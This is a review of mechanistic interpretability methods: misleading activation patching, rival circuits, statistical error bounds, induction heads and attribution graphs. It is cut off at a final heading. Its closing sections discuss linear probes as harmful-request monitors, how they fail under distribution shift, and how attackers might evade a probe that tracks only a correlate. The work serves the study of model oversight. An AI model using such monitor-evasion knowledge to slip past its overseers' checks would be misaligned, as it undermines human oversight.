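*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under all matching interventions does not show which part of the network represents which variable. A claim about location also requires each variable to have its own separate block of the network's activations. Geiger and colleagues' original method met this condition by swapping named groups of neurons. With a learned map, the blocks consist of the map's coordinates, so a claim such as "this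 layer carries x + y" is only as credible as the map.

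## When interventions mislead

An intervention can have a real effect on the output and still support a false explanation. Overwriting an activation may put the network into a state that no prompt produces, and the effect may then come from components that are inactive in normal use. Even when the state is realistic, several rival circuits may pass the same test. Researchers have argued since 2023 about how often interventions mislead and what to do about it.

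### States that no prompt produces

Suppose that a layer stores the number of a sentence's subject in two entries, h₁ and h₂. Singular prompts always produce (4, 0) and plural prompts (0, 4). The later layers then compute a score for the singular verb:

y = h₁ − h₂ + 2 · max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 5)

On real prompts, h₁ + h₂ is 4, so the last term is zero and y is 4 or −4. If a researcher patches h₁ from a singular prompt into a plural run, she creates the state (4, 4). The first two terms, the network's usual mechanism, cancel out, but the last term becomes 6. The score rises from −4 to 6, higher than on a real singular prompt, and she concludes that h₁ controls the verb by itself. But in normal runs, h₁ accounts for only half of the difference between singular and plural.

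Mean ablation can cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. The mean of the two clusters is (2, 2), which also never occurs. Each neuron in the next layer stays within its usual range there, because its input is the average of its inputs on the two kinds of prompt. But suppose two of these neurons compute max(0, h₁ − 2) and max(0, h₂ − 2). On every real prompt, one outputs 2 and the other outputs 0. At the mean, both output 0, so a later neuron that is active only when both output 0 would become active for the first time. Mean ablation would then measure the effect of that neuron along with the loss of information about number.

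In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that swapping individual entries between enough pairs of activations will produce some results outside the region that natural activations occupy, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. For example, if the region is a disc of radius r, a swap can land r√2 from the centre. They also found that three popular methods moved language models' activations away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two classes of prompt, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping learned directions. Zhang and Nanda had earlier seen a similar effect when added noise split the attention of the name-copying heads.

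### When a departure does harm

Some unnatural states are harmless. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then adding v to the activation changes nothing downstream. Grant and colleagues stress that harm also depends on the claim being made. An experiment that puts the model in an unnatural state can show that a direction is able to control the output, but not that the model normally works this way.

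Their example of a harmful case has two classes with two natural states each:

- Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

One later neuron computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero for all four. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class-B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The neuron's value is now 0.5, and the network answers A for that reason alone. (With the second class-B state, the patch succeeds through a neuron that class A really uses.)

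As a check, they moved the patched state to the nearest mixture of class-A states. The network stopped answering A, which they took as confirmation that the effect came from the unnatural state. The check is weaker than it looks because the network never produces the nearest mixture either. That mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), exactly halfway between the two class-A states. It gets a score of zero, so the network doesn't assign the average of the two class-A states to class A.

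Hidden activity can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the patched network gives a third answer, C, once a separate context value passes 0.75, whereas on natural states the value would have to pass 1.25. A researcher who tested only context values below 0.75 would see nothing wrong.

Their partial remedy is to train the intervention so that the patched activation is close to the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a synthetic task, this cut the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing interchange accuracy, and the learned directions transferred better to classes left out of training. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small amount of pressure toward the average also reduced the distance without reducing accuracy. But because the target is an average, the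 remedy could fail when one class has several clusters, as in their example. They also say that a smaller distance does not rule out active hidden pathways.

### A direction with a borrowed effect

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, described a more deceptive case. It concerns methods that patch a direction in activation space, such as distributed alignment search. A version of their example is a network with one input x and three internal values:

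a := x, d := 0, m := x and y := m + 2d

The output equals x, and m does all the work. The value a is correlated with the input, but the output ignores it. The value d could move the output strongly, but it is zero on every input. Now patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

| Patch | a, d, m afterwards | y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| a only | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| d only | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
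| m only | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Direction halfway between a and d | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the direction is v = (1, 1)/√2 in the plane of a and d. The base run has a component of 1/√2 along v, and the source run has 5/√2. The patch adds the difference, 4/√2, times v, which raises a and d by 2 each. The output becomes 5, as it would if the researcher had found where the network stores x. But her direction gets its information about x from a and its effect on the output from d, and it leaves out m.

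Patching a and d separately shows that the original result was misleading, because neither patch has any effect on its own. Makelov and colleagues reported the same phenomenon in trained models, on the name task and in the recall of facts. They linked it to fact editing, where it may help explain why an edit can succeed at a layer that tracing does not identify. They did not reject the method altogether. On the name task, they found a direction that held up under testing, at a location that earlier circuit analysis had already implicated. Grant and colleagues observe that a direction that does not vary across inputs can move only if an intervention creates an unnatural state, so this phenomenon is a special case of the problem of unnatural states.

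### The same network in other coordinates

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They also argued that the illusions Makelov and colleagues saw in practice were artefacts of how the directions were trained and evaluated.

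The three-value network illustrates the argument about definitions. Let p = a + d and q = d − a. The same computation can then be written as p := x, q := −x and y := m + p + q. Suppose that p and q are the network's actual neurons. One pushes the output up and the other pushes it down by the same amount, so they cancel. Name movers and negative name movers oppose each other in a similar way, though less exactly.

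The suspicious patch changed (a, d) from (1, 0) to (3, 2), so p went from 1 to 5 and q stayed at −1. In these coordinates, it is an ordinary patch of a single neuron. It supports the claim that neuron p carries x and raises the output, which is true and which few people would call an illusion. It does not support the claim that the output equals x *because of* p, which is false since q normally cancels p. Both points hold whichever coordinates we use.

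That seems to settle part of the dispute. Patching along a mixture of an inert direction and a dormant one is not always a mistake, but a successful patch doesn't show how the network normally gets its answer. How often this matters in real models has to be tested.

### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in language models to test whether successful interventions work through the right mechanism. They used four models, from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and two tasks, choosing "is" or "are" and choosing "he" or "she". A planted unit computes max(0, u · x − b), where x is the input to a later layer, u is a direction and b is slightly higher than u · x ever gets on the test prompts. The unit therefore outputs zero on all of those prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged.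 When an intervention succeeds, the researchers switch the planted pathway off. If the success disappears, the intervention worked through the wrong mechanism.

Measuring how far patched activations lie from natural ones failed to identify the false successes on the pronoun task. Two common distance measures did worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, and the false successes were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small, normal-looking changes alter the decision, while genuine successes often needed larger changes. The result may therefore depend partly on how strong they made the pathways.

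The paper's own test, which looks further downstream, worked better. It limits each later MLP neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. When the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, the test identified false successes with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was new, as with the average in the two-cluster example, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity with nearby natural ones raised the AUROC to at least 0.73 in most of those cases, but not on Qwen's pronoun task.

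Distributed alignment search also often found hidden pathways. When it was trained on the pronoun task in models that had visible pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on hidden ones. For verbs, the figure was at most about 7% in GPT-2 small and 47% to 76% in Qwen. Training rewards any direction that produces the predicted answer, so the search can use whichever pathway is easiest. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, a penalty for unnatural downstream activity cut the share of successes that depended mainly on hidden pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

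None of this shows that such pathways exist in ordinary models. When Liu and Chen applied their downstream test to the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range activity. They then barred the search from using the most prominent direction at the chosen location, or the one it had found before, to see whether it would succeed by illegitimate means. In the larger Pythia model, the search succeeded 2,232 times, and the test flagged none of these successes. It more likely succeeded because the real information occupies more directions than they had excluded.

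Qwen was the exception, because about 30% of the search's successes on the verb task relied on out-of-range activity when one or four of the main directions were off limits. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, since nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers may react to the test itself.

The results support Wu and colleagues on standard interventions, at least for simple grammatical choices, and Makelov and colleagues on what can happen when an optimiser searches in the wrong place. The question remains open because the downstream test caught 80% to 94% of the planted cases with out-of-range neurons but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination was unnatural. Trained models could therefore contain many pathways of the second kind despite the low rate of 0.8%.

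### Several circuits that all pass

Even when every intervention is realistic and every effect is real, the evidence may fit more than one explanation. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's behaviour has a unique mechanistic explanation. They trained networks on simple Boolean functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm fitted different parts of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that many incompatible circuits remained even after selecting for both faithfulness and minimality.

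These are toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in a language model. But a larger network has far more candidate circuits, so there is little reason to expect the problem to go away.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyzes the smallest possible case, an OR network whose nodes A and B both copy the input X. Of the four candidate circuits (neither node, A alone, B alone, or both), only the empty one fails the faithfulness criterion.

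Preferring the smallest circuit makes things worse because it rules out the circuit that contains both nodes. It also leaves A and B tied, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged, and so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

The paper then adds interventions on single nodes. Setting A to 1 makes the network output 1 on every input. A circuit that contains only B predicts that the output still equals X, which is wrong whenever X is 0. Setting B to 1 refutes the circuit that contains only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result.

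Adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that pass them all perfectly. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted maps shows that even a high score on richer tests doesn't guarantee that an explanation is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also distinguishes between measuring a component's indirect effect and locating the mechanism in that component. The indirect effect has a definite value once someone has specified the model and the intervention, but the question of where the mechanism is located may have no definite answer, because another component may do the same job.

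The lack of a unique explanation can matter in practice, because two circuits that give the same results on current tests can give different results on later ones. Méloux and colleagues allow that a pragmatist may be satisfied with an explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and helps to change it. But someone who removes A from the OR network to disable a behaviour will find that the behaviour survives, because B is enough to produce it. If the tests rule out neither A nor B, an accurate report says that either is enough, rather than naming only the node the search returned.

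### Writing the assumptions down

Economists who claim a causal effect usually state the conditions under which their data would reveal it. Two position papers from 2026 argue that interpretability researchers should do the same. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify each study's estimand (the exact quantity to be measured), the kinds of intervention it relies on, and its equivalence class (all the explanations that fit its evidence equally well).

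In steering, researchers add a multiple of some direction to a model's activations, and the model becomes, say, more polite. The experiment measures well how much the output changes at a given steering strength. It doesn't establish that the model represents politeness along that direction, because the direction may mix several concepts, other directions may work equally well, and the steered model may be using a shortcut. Evidence that the direction works on new kinds of text and affects little besides politeness would narrow the possible explanations.

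Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, go further and ask for a numbered section of assumptions in every paper that makes a causal claim. For each core assumption, they want the section to include a test, an analysis of what changes if the assumption fails, or a finding that would count against it. For activation patching, the assumptions are that the chosen components cover all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and that the metric measures the behaviour of interest. In the OR network, a circuit containing only A violates the first assumption, and Makelov and colleagues' example violates the second.

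Lin and Liu examined ten papers from the main branches of the field to show that the norm is needed. None had a section dedicated to assumptions, six discussed some assumptions, and four stated none. Lin and Liu judged that eight of the ten wholly or partly substituted a score such as faithfulness for an argument about why the evidence identifies the mechanism. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated section.

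The larger audit adds almost no evidence on that point, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year, so they could not have found a section in the body of a paper. They also disagreed a lot. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed assumptions at all. The audit counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for an argument, depending on how it resolved disagreements. The evidence for the missing sections therefore comes from the ten papers, which were picked deliberately and coded by one person.

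A paper that lacks such a section may also still have run the tests. The audit records no test that could have refuted Wang and colleagues' account of the name task, but Wang and colleagues searched for the subsets of heads on which their circuit failed worst and reported that it was incomplete. They also correctly predicted that repeating the other name would cause errors. A heading would have made these tests easier to find without improving the evidence, and Lin and Liu acknowledge the worry that such sections could become boilerplate. Asking for the section is still reasonable, because it takes little effort to write and gives reviewers specific claims they can ask someone to check, such as "patching does not wake a dormant pathway".

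Leask and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were absent from a smaller one. This result is hard to reconcile with the assumption that such features are the model's own basic units, which Lin and Liu say earlier papers had left unstated.

### Exact runs and uncertain concepts

Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable. This sounds odd, since anyone can run a transformer twice on the same prompt. Part of the confusion is that researchers use "counterfactual" differently. Mueller applies it to any intervention that gives a component a value it would not have taken on that input, which covers nearly all patching and ablation. Joshi and colleagues reserve the word for what would have happened in one particular case.

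Many counterfactual questions about activations have exact answers. If a model complied with a harmful request, a researcher can rerun the prompt with a certain head's output set to zero to find out what the logits would have been. She has to specify whether later components can respond to the change or must keep their original values. When later components compensate for the missing head, which is called self-repair, these two versions of the question can have very different answers, but both are exact.

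Now suppose she asks whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. To answer this, she needs to know which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm, and nothing in the run tells her. Let c be an activation that is 1 when a request is recognisably harmful, and t one that is 1 when it is recognisably about weapons. In all her other prompts, the two coincide. The score for refusing is

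y = 4t − 2

She takes the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, (1, 1), and adds it to the run where a disguise had kept both c and t at 0. The score rises from −2 to 2, and the model refuses. The counterfactual about the activations is right, but the one about harm is wrong because this network refuses only requests about weapons.

More runs on the same prompts won't help. She needs harmful requests unrelated to weapons, or harmless requests about them. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic, and they describe a sparse autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. It provably recovers the concepts, up to their order and scale, if they vary enough in the data. If two concepts always change together, it can't separate them. The runs can therefore be exact while the counterfactuals remain unverified, because the uncertainty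 is about which concept a vector represents.

### Error bars for causal findings

Some disagreement between circuits is ordinary sampling error. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated the integrated-gradients edge search, resampling the inputs, paraphrasing the prompts and varying the settings. The circuits differed considerably from run to run. A published circuit is therefore one draw from a distribution, and readers need to know how much circuits vary across it.

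*Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides error bounds for scores such as patching recovery and interchange accuracy. Each score is an average over prompts and interventions. If individual results lie between 0 and 1, the number of tests needed to get within ε of the true average, with a probability of error of at most δ, is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence requires 738 tests. The guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance, but many people check the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good. The paper therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. After 2,000 prompts on the name task, the margin was about 0.07 for a simple version and about 0.005 for a version that adapts to the variance of the results.

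Choosing the best of many candidates requires another correction. A researcher who tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and reports the best one can divide δ by 144, which makes the fixed-sample margin about 1.5 times as wide.

A tight interval around a circuit's recovery does not show that the circuit is the mechanism behind the behaviour. On the name task, circuits of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads all recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the behaviour, and 110 prompts were enough to certify that the smallest recovered more than 90%. Recovery alone gives little reason to prefer one of these circuits to another. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* says that it addresses estimation and leaves identification open.

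The choice of interventions can also affect a score far more than sampling error. In a handwritten-digit classifier, the same paper kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer and tested the reduced network by swapping activations between images. The reduced network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of a swap, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are sound, but reporting either simply as "fidelity", without the swap probability, would mislead readers.

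### Richer interventions have a price

These examples don't support going back to observation. In Makelov and colleagues' network, a and m both equal x on every input, so no recording can show that the output depends on m. In the OR network, A, B and the output are always identical. Further interventions exposed both mistakes, patching a and d separately in the first network and setting one node without the other in the second.

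Recordings help check an intervention. Liu and Chen could limit neurons to their natural ranges only because they had recorded those ranges on ordinary prompts. The recordings were useful as part of this further intervention, but simple distances from natural activations did worse than chance on the pronoun task.

Richer interventions therefore seem to be the better remedy, but they can require states that no natural input produces. To tell the circuits of the OR network apart, a researcher has to set A to 1 while B is 0, which no prompt does because A and B always agree. The same problem arises whenever two parts of a network are redundant on all natural inputs, since any test that separates them has to break their agreement. A rule against unnatural states would leave the rival circuits indistinguishable, but without one, a hidden pathway may produce the network's response to the intervention.

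A researcher can still make the separating intervention and then check downstream for activity that never occurs in natural runs. However, this check is least reliable for redundant parts. When A is set to 1 and B to 0, each value is normal and only the combination is new, and Liu and Chen's test missed most cases of this kind.

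## What observation offers and what intervention costs

Recording a model's activations takes one run per text, while testing them by intervention takes at least one more run for each component, plus the work of preparing those runs. Researchers therefore often observe first and intervene later, and for some purposes observation is enough.

### What each approach requires

Recording activations requires texts, storage and read access to the model's internals, and training a probe also requires labels. Patching requires the ability to overwrite activations during a run, a second prompt to pair with each original, a numerical measure of the behaviour (such as the logit difference), and some idea of which components to patch. The second prompt is easy to write for "The Eiffel Tower is in" but much harder to write for a model's tone over a long conversation, where no small change of wording calls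 for a clearly different answer.

Without an idea of where to look, she can patch everything, but this is practical only in small models. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so patching each of them once takes 144 runs per pair of prompts. It has far more edges than heads because, as *MechRL* (2026) explains, every component writes to a residual stream that all later components read. Each head reads the stream three times, for its query, its key and its value. If we number the layers from 0 to 11, the stream that reaches layer l contains the embedding and the outputs of 13 components (12 heads and an MLP layer) from each earlier layer. The number of edges into layer l is therefore

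36 · (1 + 13l) + (13 + 13l)

with 36 · (1 + 13l) going into the heads and 13 + 13l into the MLP layer, which also reads the heads of its own layer. The sum over all layers, plus 157 edges into the unembedding, is 32,491. The same count for GPT-2 XL gives about 2.2 million.

| Task, for one pair of prompts | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Record every activation on one prompt | 1 forward pass | 1 forward pass |
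| Estimate the effect of every edge from gradients | 2 forward passes, 1 backward pass | 2 forward passes, 1 backward pass |
| Patch every head | 144 forward passes | 1,200 forward passes |
| Patch every edge | 32,491 forward passes | about 2.2 million forward passes |

The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 XL has about 8 times as many heads as GPT-2 small but 69 times as many edges, and each run takes about 13 times as much computation, so patching every edge takes roughly 900 times as much. More parameters don't always mean more heads, though. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) lists 144 heads for the Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 128 for the one with a billion.

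The amount of computation also depends on the number of prompts. For n pairs of prompts and k components, patching takes on the order of n · k forward passes, while the gradient estimate takes a number proportional to n (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025). *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) scored every edge of GPT-2 small on 200 prompts for each of two tasks, using integrated gradients with five steps. This took roughly 1,000 forward and backward passes per task, whereas patching would have taken 6.5 million forward passes. Syed and colleagues left edge-by-edge patching out of their comparisons on GPT-2 small because it required too much computation.

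### Estimating first and patching second

Patching every neuron individually is impractical. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At one run per second, patching them one at a time would take more than 80 years. They recommend estimating every effect from gradients, then patching components from largest estimated effect to smallest until they find the important ones.

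Real patching removes false positives from the list, but nobody tests a component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero. Kramár and colleagues found that saturated attention is one of two common causes of such misses. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, the softmax is almost flat, so the gradient is tiny even if a different query would move the head's attention elsewhere. Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly with the new query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. This takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

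The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component adds 10 to the metric directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −9.9, an error of 10%, the estimated total effect is 0.1. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to bound the probability of having missed a large effect.

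### Looking without a hypothesis

Patching reveals only what differs between two prompts, so a researcher has to think of that difference first. Observation works on any text. Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicted each token of the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel before and after the narrow window in training when in-context learning improves. Its predictions improved mainly on sequences that had already occurred, such as the later tokens of "The Dursleys". They got worse where something new followed a familiar word. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", for example, the model predicted "Dursley" again where the text had "Mrs Potter". The researchers call this check anecdotal, and they already suspected induction heads, but the same comparison would have revealed the role of repetition even to someone with no hypothesis.

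Observation can also score every head in one run. Yin and Steinhardt feed a model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. At the i-th token of the second copy, an induction head should attend to token i + 1 of the first copy, so they compute

induction score = average over i of a(r′ᵢ, rᵢ₊₁)

where r and r′ are the first and second copies and a is the attention weight. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of ordinary language can't produce a high score. In eight small open models, according to *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best head scored between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. This makes it easy to pick candidates for ablation. The score covers only where a head attends, however, and Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head also requires it to raise the logit of the token it attends to.

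Training is the third area where observation takes little compute. If the developer saved snapshots, recording one run of each shows when a structure appeared, which can't be learned from the finished model. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the loss at the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) below the loss at the 50th before the window in which induction heads formed, and about 0.4 nats below it afterwards. The only bump in the loss curve occurred in the same window. For the large models, though, they had only 15 snapshots, so they could not tell whether two changes between the same pair of snapshots happened together.

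### How Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence

Few interpretability papers have separated correlational from causal evidence as carefully as theirs. They gave each claim a grade for three kinds of model:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
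| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The grades for causal evidence are based mainly on removing heads, which the researchers did only in smaller models. In a model without MLPs, in-context learning must be a sum of contributions from attention heads, so ablating them one by one gives a nearly complete account of it. In a model with MLPs, it could also come from interactions between MLP and attention layers, so the evidence that induction heads account for most of it is weaker.

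The change of architecture that moved the window let each head mix the previous token into its keys directly, so an induction head no longer needed help from an earlier layer:

new k(j) = s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j − 1)

k(j) is the key at position j, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. One-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, now developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier. This counts against the rival explanation that the window is when a model learns to combine layers, and that this skill improves in-context learning in several ways. A one-layer model has no layers to combine. The researchers rated this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where the change made less difference.

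### What later experiments found

Some of the later disagreement is about what "in-context learning" means. Olsson and colleagues measured it by the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Most people now use the term for few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt scored heads as induction heads and as function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function vector heads carry a compact encoding of the task, such as "capitalise the word". To find them, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts, and measured how much this helped the model to answer. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. But the two scores were correlated, so ablating one group also removed some heads that had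 the other property.

They therefore repeated the ablations and spared any head that ranked in the top 2% on the other score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still hurt it badly. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

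This comparison is good evidence that induction heads are not the main driver of few-shot learning in larger models, but it doesn't refute Olsson and colleagues' claim about the fall in loss. It also gives function vector heads an advantage, because the researchers chose them for their causal effect on few-shot tasks and chose induction heads for their attention on random tokens. Testing on separate tasks reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

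Recordings from training showed something the ablations could not, which is that many function vector heads started as induction heads and changed later, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the more complex mechanism easier to learn. If so, induction heads could matter a great deal for how few-shot learning develops but contribute very little to it afterward.

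*Reading Without a Reader* reports a smaller test, which zeroed the single best induction head in each of eight models and compared the damage with that from zeroing 24 random heads. The effect was significant in three models and weak or absent in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did about as much damage or more. The test could easily have missed a real contribution, since a model usually has several induction heads and the others may compensate for the one removed.

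The most direct way to test a claim about development is to change the training. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added short snippets to the training text in which 20 random tokens appear twice in a row. The snippets reliably made induction heads more active, but few-shot scores on standard benchmarks hardly moved. Among the models with a billion parameters, the best variant scored 24.3, compared with 24.2 for the model trained only on natural text. Ablating the strongest induction heads did the most relative damage in models trained without the snippets. The extra induction activity was apparently spread out and redundant, so a researcher going by induction scores would have misjudged which models relied most on their strongest heads.

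*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) combines observation and intervention in a tiny transformer whose behaviour depends on 19 quantities. Three of them grew large during training, and together they form an induction head. When the researchers trained the model again with only those three free to change, the head emerged as before, or slightly sooner, so the other 16 weren't needed for it to form in this model. Such experiments need a full training run for every condition, but they are also possible in larger models. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) studies models of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters whose training signal doesn't reward copying.

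### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced a method that first observes a model and then intervenes on it. *Circuit Tracing* applied it to an 18-layer language model. The method depends on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but are trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. They do this using a long list of features, most of which are inactive at any one time. In the cross-layer version that Anthropic used, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers.

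A graph explains one output on one prompt:

1. Run the prompt and replace every MLP layer with its transcoder.
2. Add back the error, which is the difference between the MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's. The result is called a local replacement model, and on this prompt it behaves exactly like the original.
3. Hold the attention weights and the divisors that rescale the residual stream at their recorded values.
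4. Compute how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the logits.
5. Drop the small contributions, then group and label the remaining features, mostly by hand.
6. Change some of the features in the original model and see whether the output moves as the graph predicts.

After the third step, everything between one feature and the next is linear, so the contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

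A(s → t) = aₛ · dₛᵀ · J · eₜ

where aₛ is the activity of s, dₛ is the vector that s writes to the residual stream, eₜ is the vector that t reads from it, and J describes how the frozen layers in between transform the stream. If s has an activity of 2 and the rest of the product is 1.5, it contributes 3. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes, the contributions to a feature sum exactly to its input. The graph can be very large, so *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) computes contributions only for the 7,500 most influential features.

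The sixth step is necessary because the graph describes the replacement, not the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, explains that experiments on the replacement will always agree with the graph because the graph was derived from it. The study therefore ablated single features in the original image generator and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. It reports agreement similar to that found in earlier work on a language model. Step 2 makes this check even more important, because the error terms guarantee the right output on the prompt being studied even if the transcoders are poor imitations. A matching output is therefore no evidence that the features capture the mechanism.

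Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output. According to a summary in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, the method gave researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts. That makes it suitable for exploration but not for processing prompts in bulk. The summary adds that features that prevent an output are hard to interpret, and that the graphs don't explain why a head attends where it does.

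Freezing attention can hide the essential step of a circuit, as it does in the induction circuit. That step is the match between a later head's query at the second "Tamsin" and the information that an earlier head wrote at "Okafor". With attention frozen, the graph shows a path from "Okafor" to the output but not the match that made the later head attend to "Okafor". The graph also omits the earlier head altogether, because that head only helped to determine where the later head attends.

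Where attribution graphs work, they suggest what to test. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses them to study whether a model settles on a word, such as a rhyme, before writing it. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), that analysis counts a feature as a planning feature only if it predicts the word before the model writes it and changing it affects whether the model writes that word. Researchers can check the first condition by recording the model's activations, but they have to intervene to check the second. *circuit-tracer*, the open-source library for these graphs, supports both recording and intervention.

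### When prediction is enough

Arora, in *The Hittite problem*, objects that probing doesn't show what the model itself uses. This is a good objection if the aim is to explain the model, but a monitor has a different purpose.

A company that wants to flag harmful requests as a model processes them could train a linear probe on the activations and raise an alarm when the probe's score passes a threshold. In the toy refusal network whose later activation has no effect on the output, a probe on that activation would be a perfect monitor. A linear probe also takes little extra compute, because the model computes its activations anyway. In GPT-2 small, it adds fewer than 800 multiplications per token to the more than 100 million the model already does.

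A monitor's usefulness depends on how often it is right on the requests it receives. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the probe catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, then out of 100,000 requests it flags 95 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. Only about 9% of its alarms are correct, and no causal analysis of the activation would improve that figure. Prediction alone can also save effort in research, since a probe that predicts whether patching an activation will succeed, like the ones for written-out reasoning, could let researchers skip many patching runs.

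Probes can fail when the distribution of inputs changes. Joshi and colleagues cite Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who found that probes on sparse-autoencoder features failed under such a shift, and a 2021 study with similar results for ordinary probes. Joshi and colleagues think the training data did not determine which features should generalise.

Suppose that harm and weapons always coincide in the training data, as in the earlier example of the model that refuses only requests about weapons. A probe that detects only weapons scores 100% on held-out requests of the same kind, but it misses a request for help with poisoning a neighbour. An intervention might not have revealed this problem to the company. If the model's refusals depend on the same activation, patching it changes the model's behaviour, so the probe's direction would pass a causal test for refusal and still be a poor monitor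 for harm. Testing the probe on more varied requests would expose the problem, and the company can do that without overwriting any activations.

A monitor should track a cause of the behaviour, rather than just a correlate, when people are trying to evade detection. An attacker may find inputs that change a merely correlated activation without changing the behaviour. This is harder when the behaviour depends on the activation, because suppressing the activation tends to suppress the behaviour too, although a redundant pathway could still produce it.

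### The pragmatic position and the causal reply

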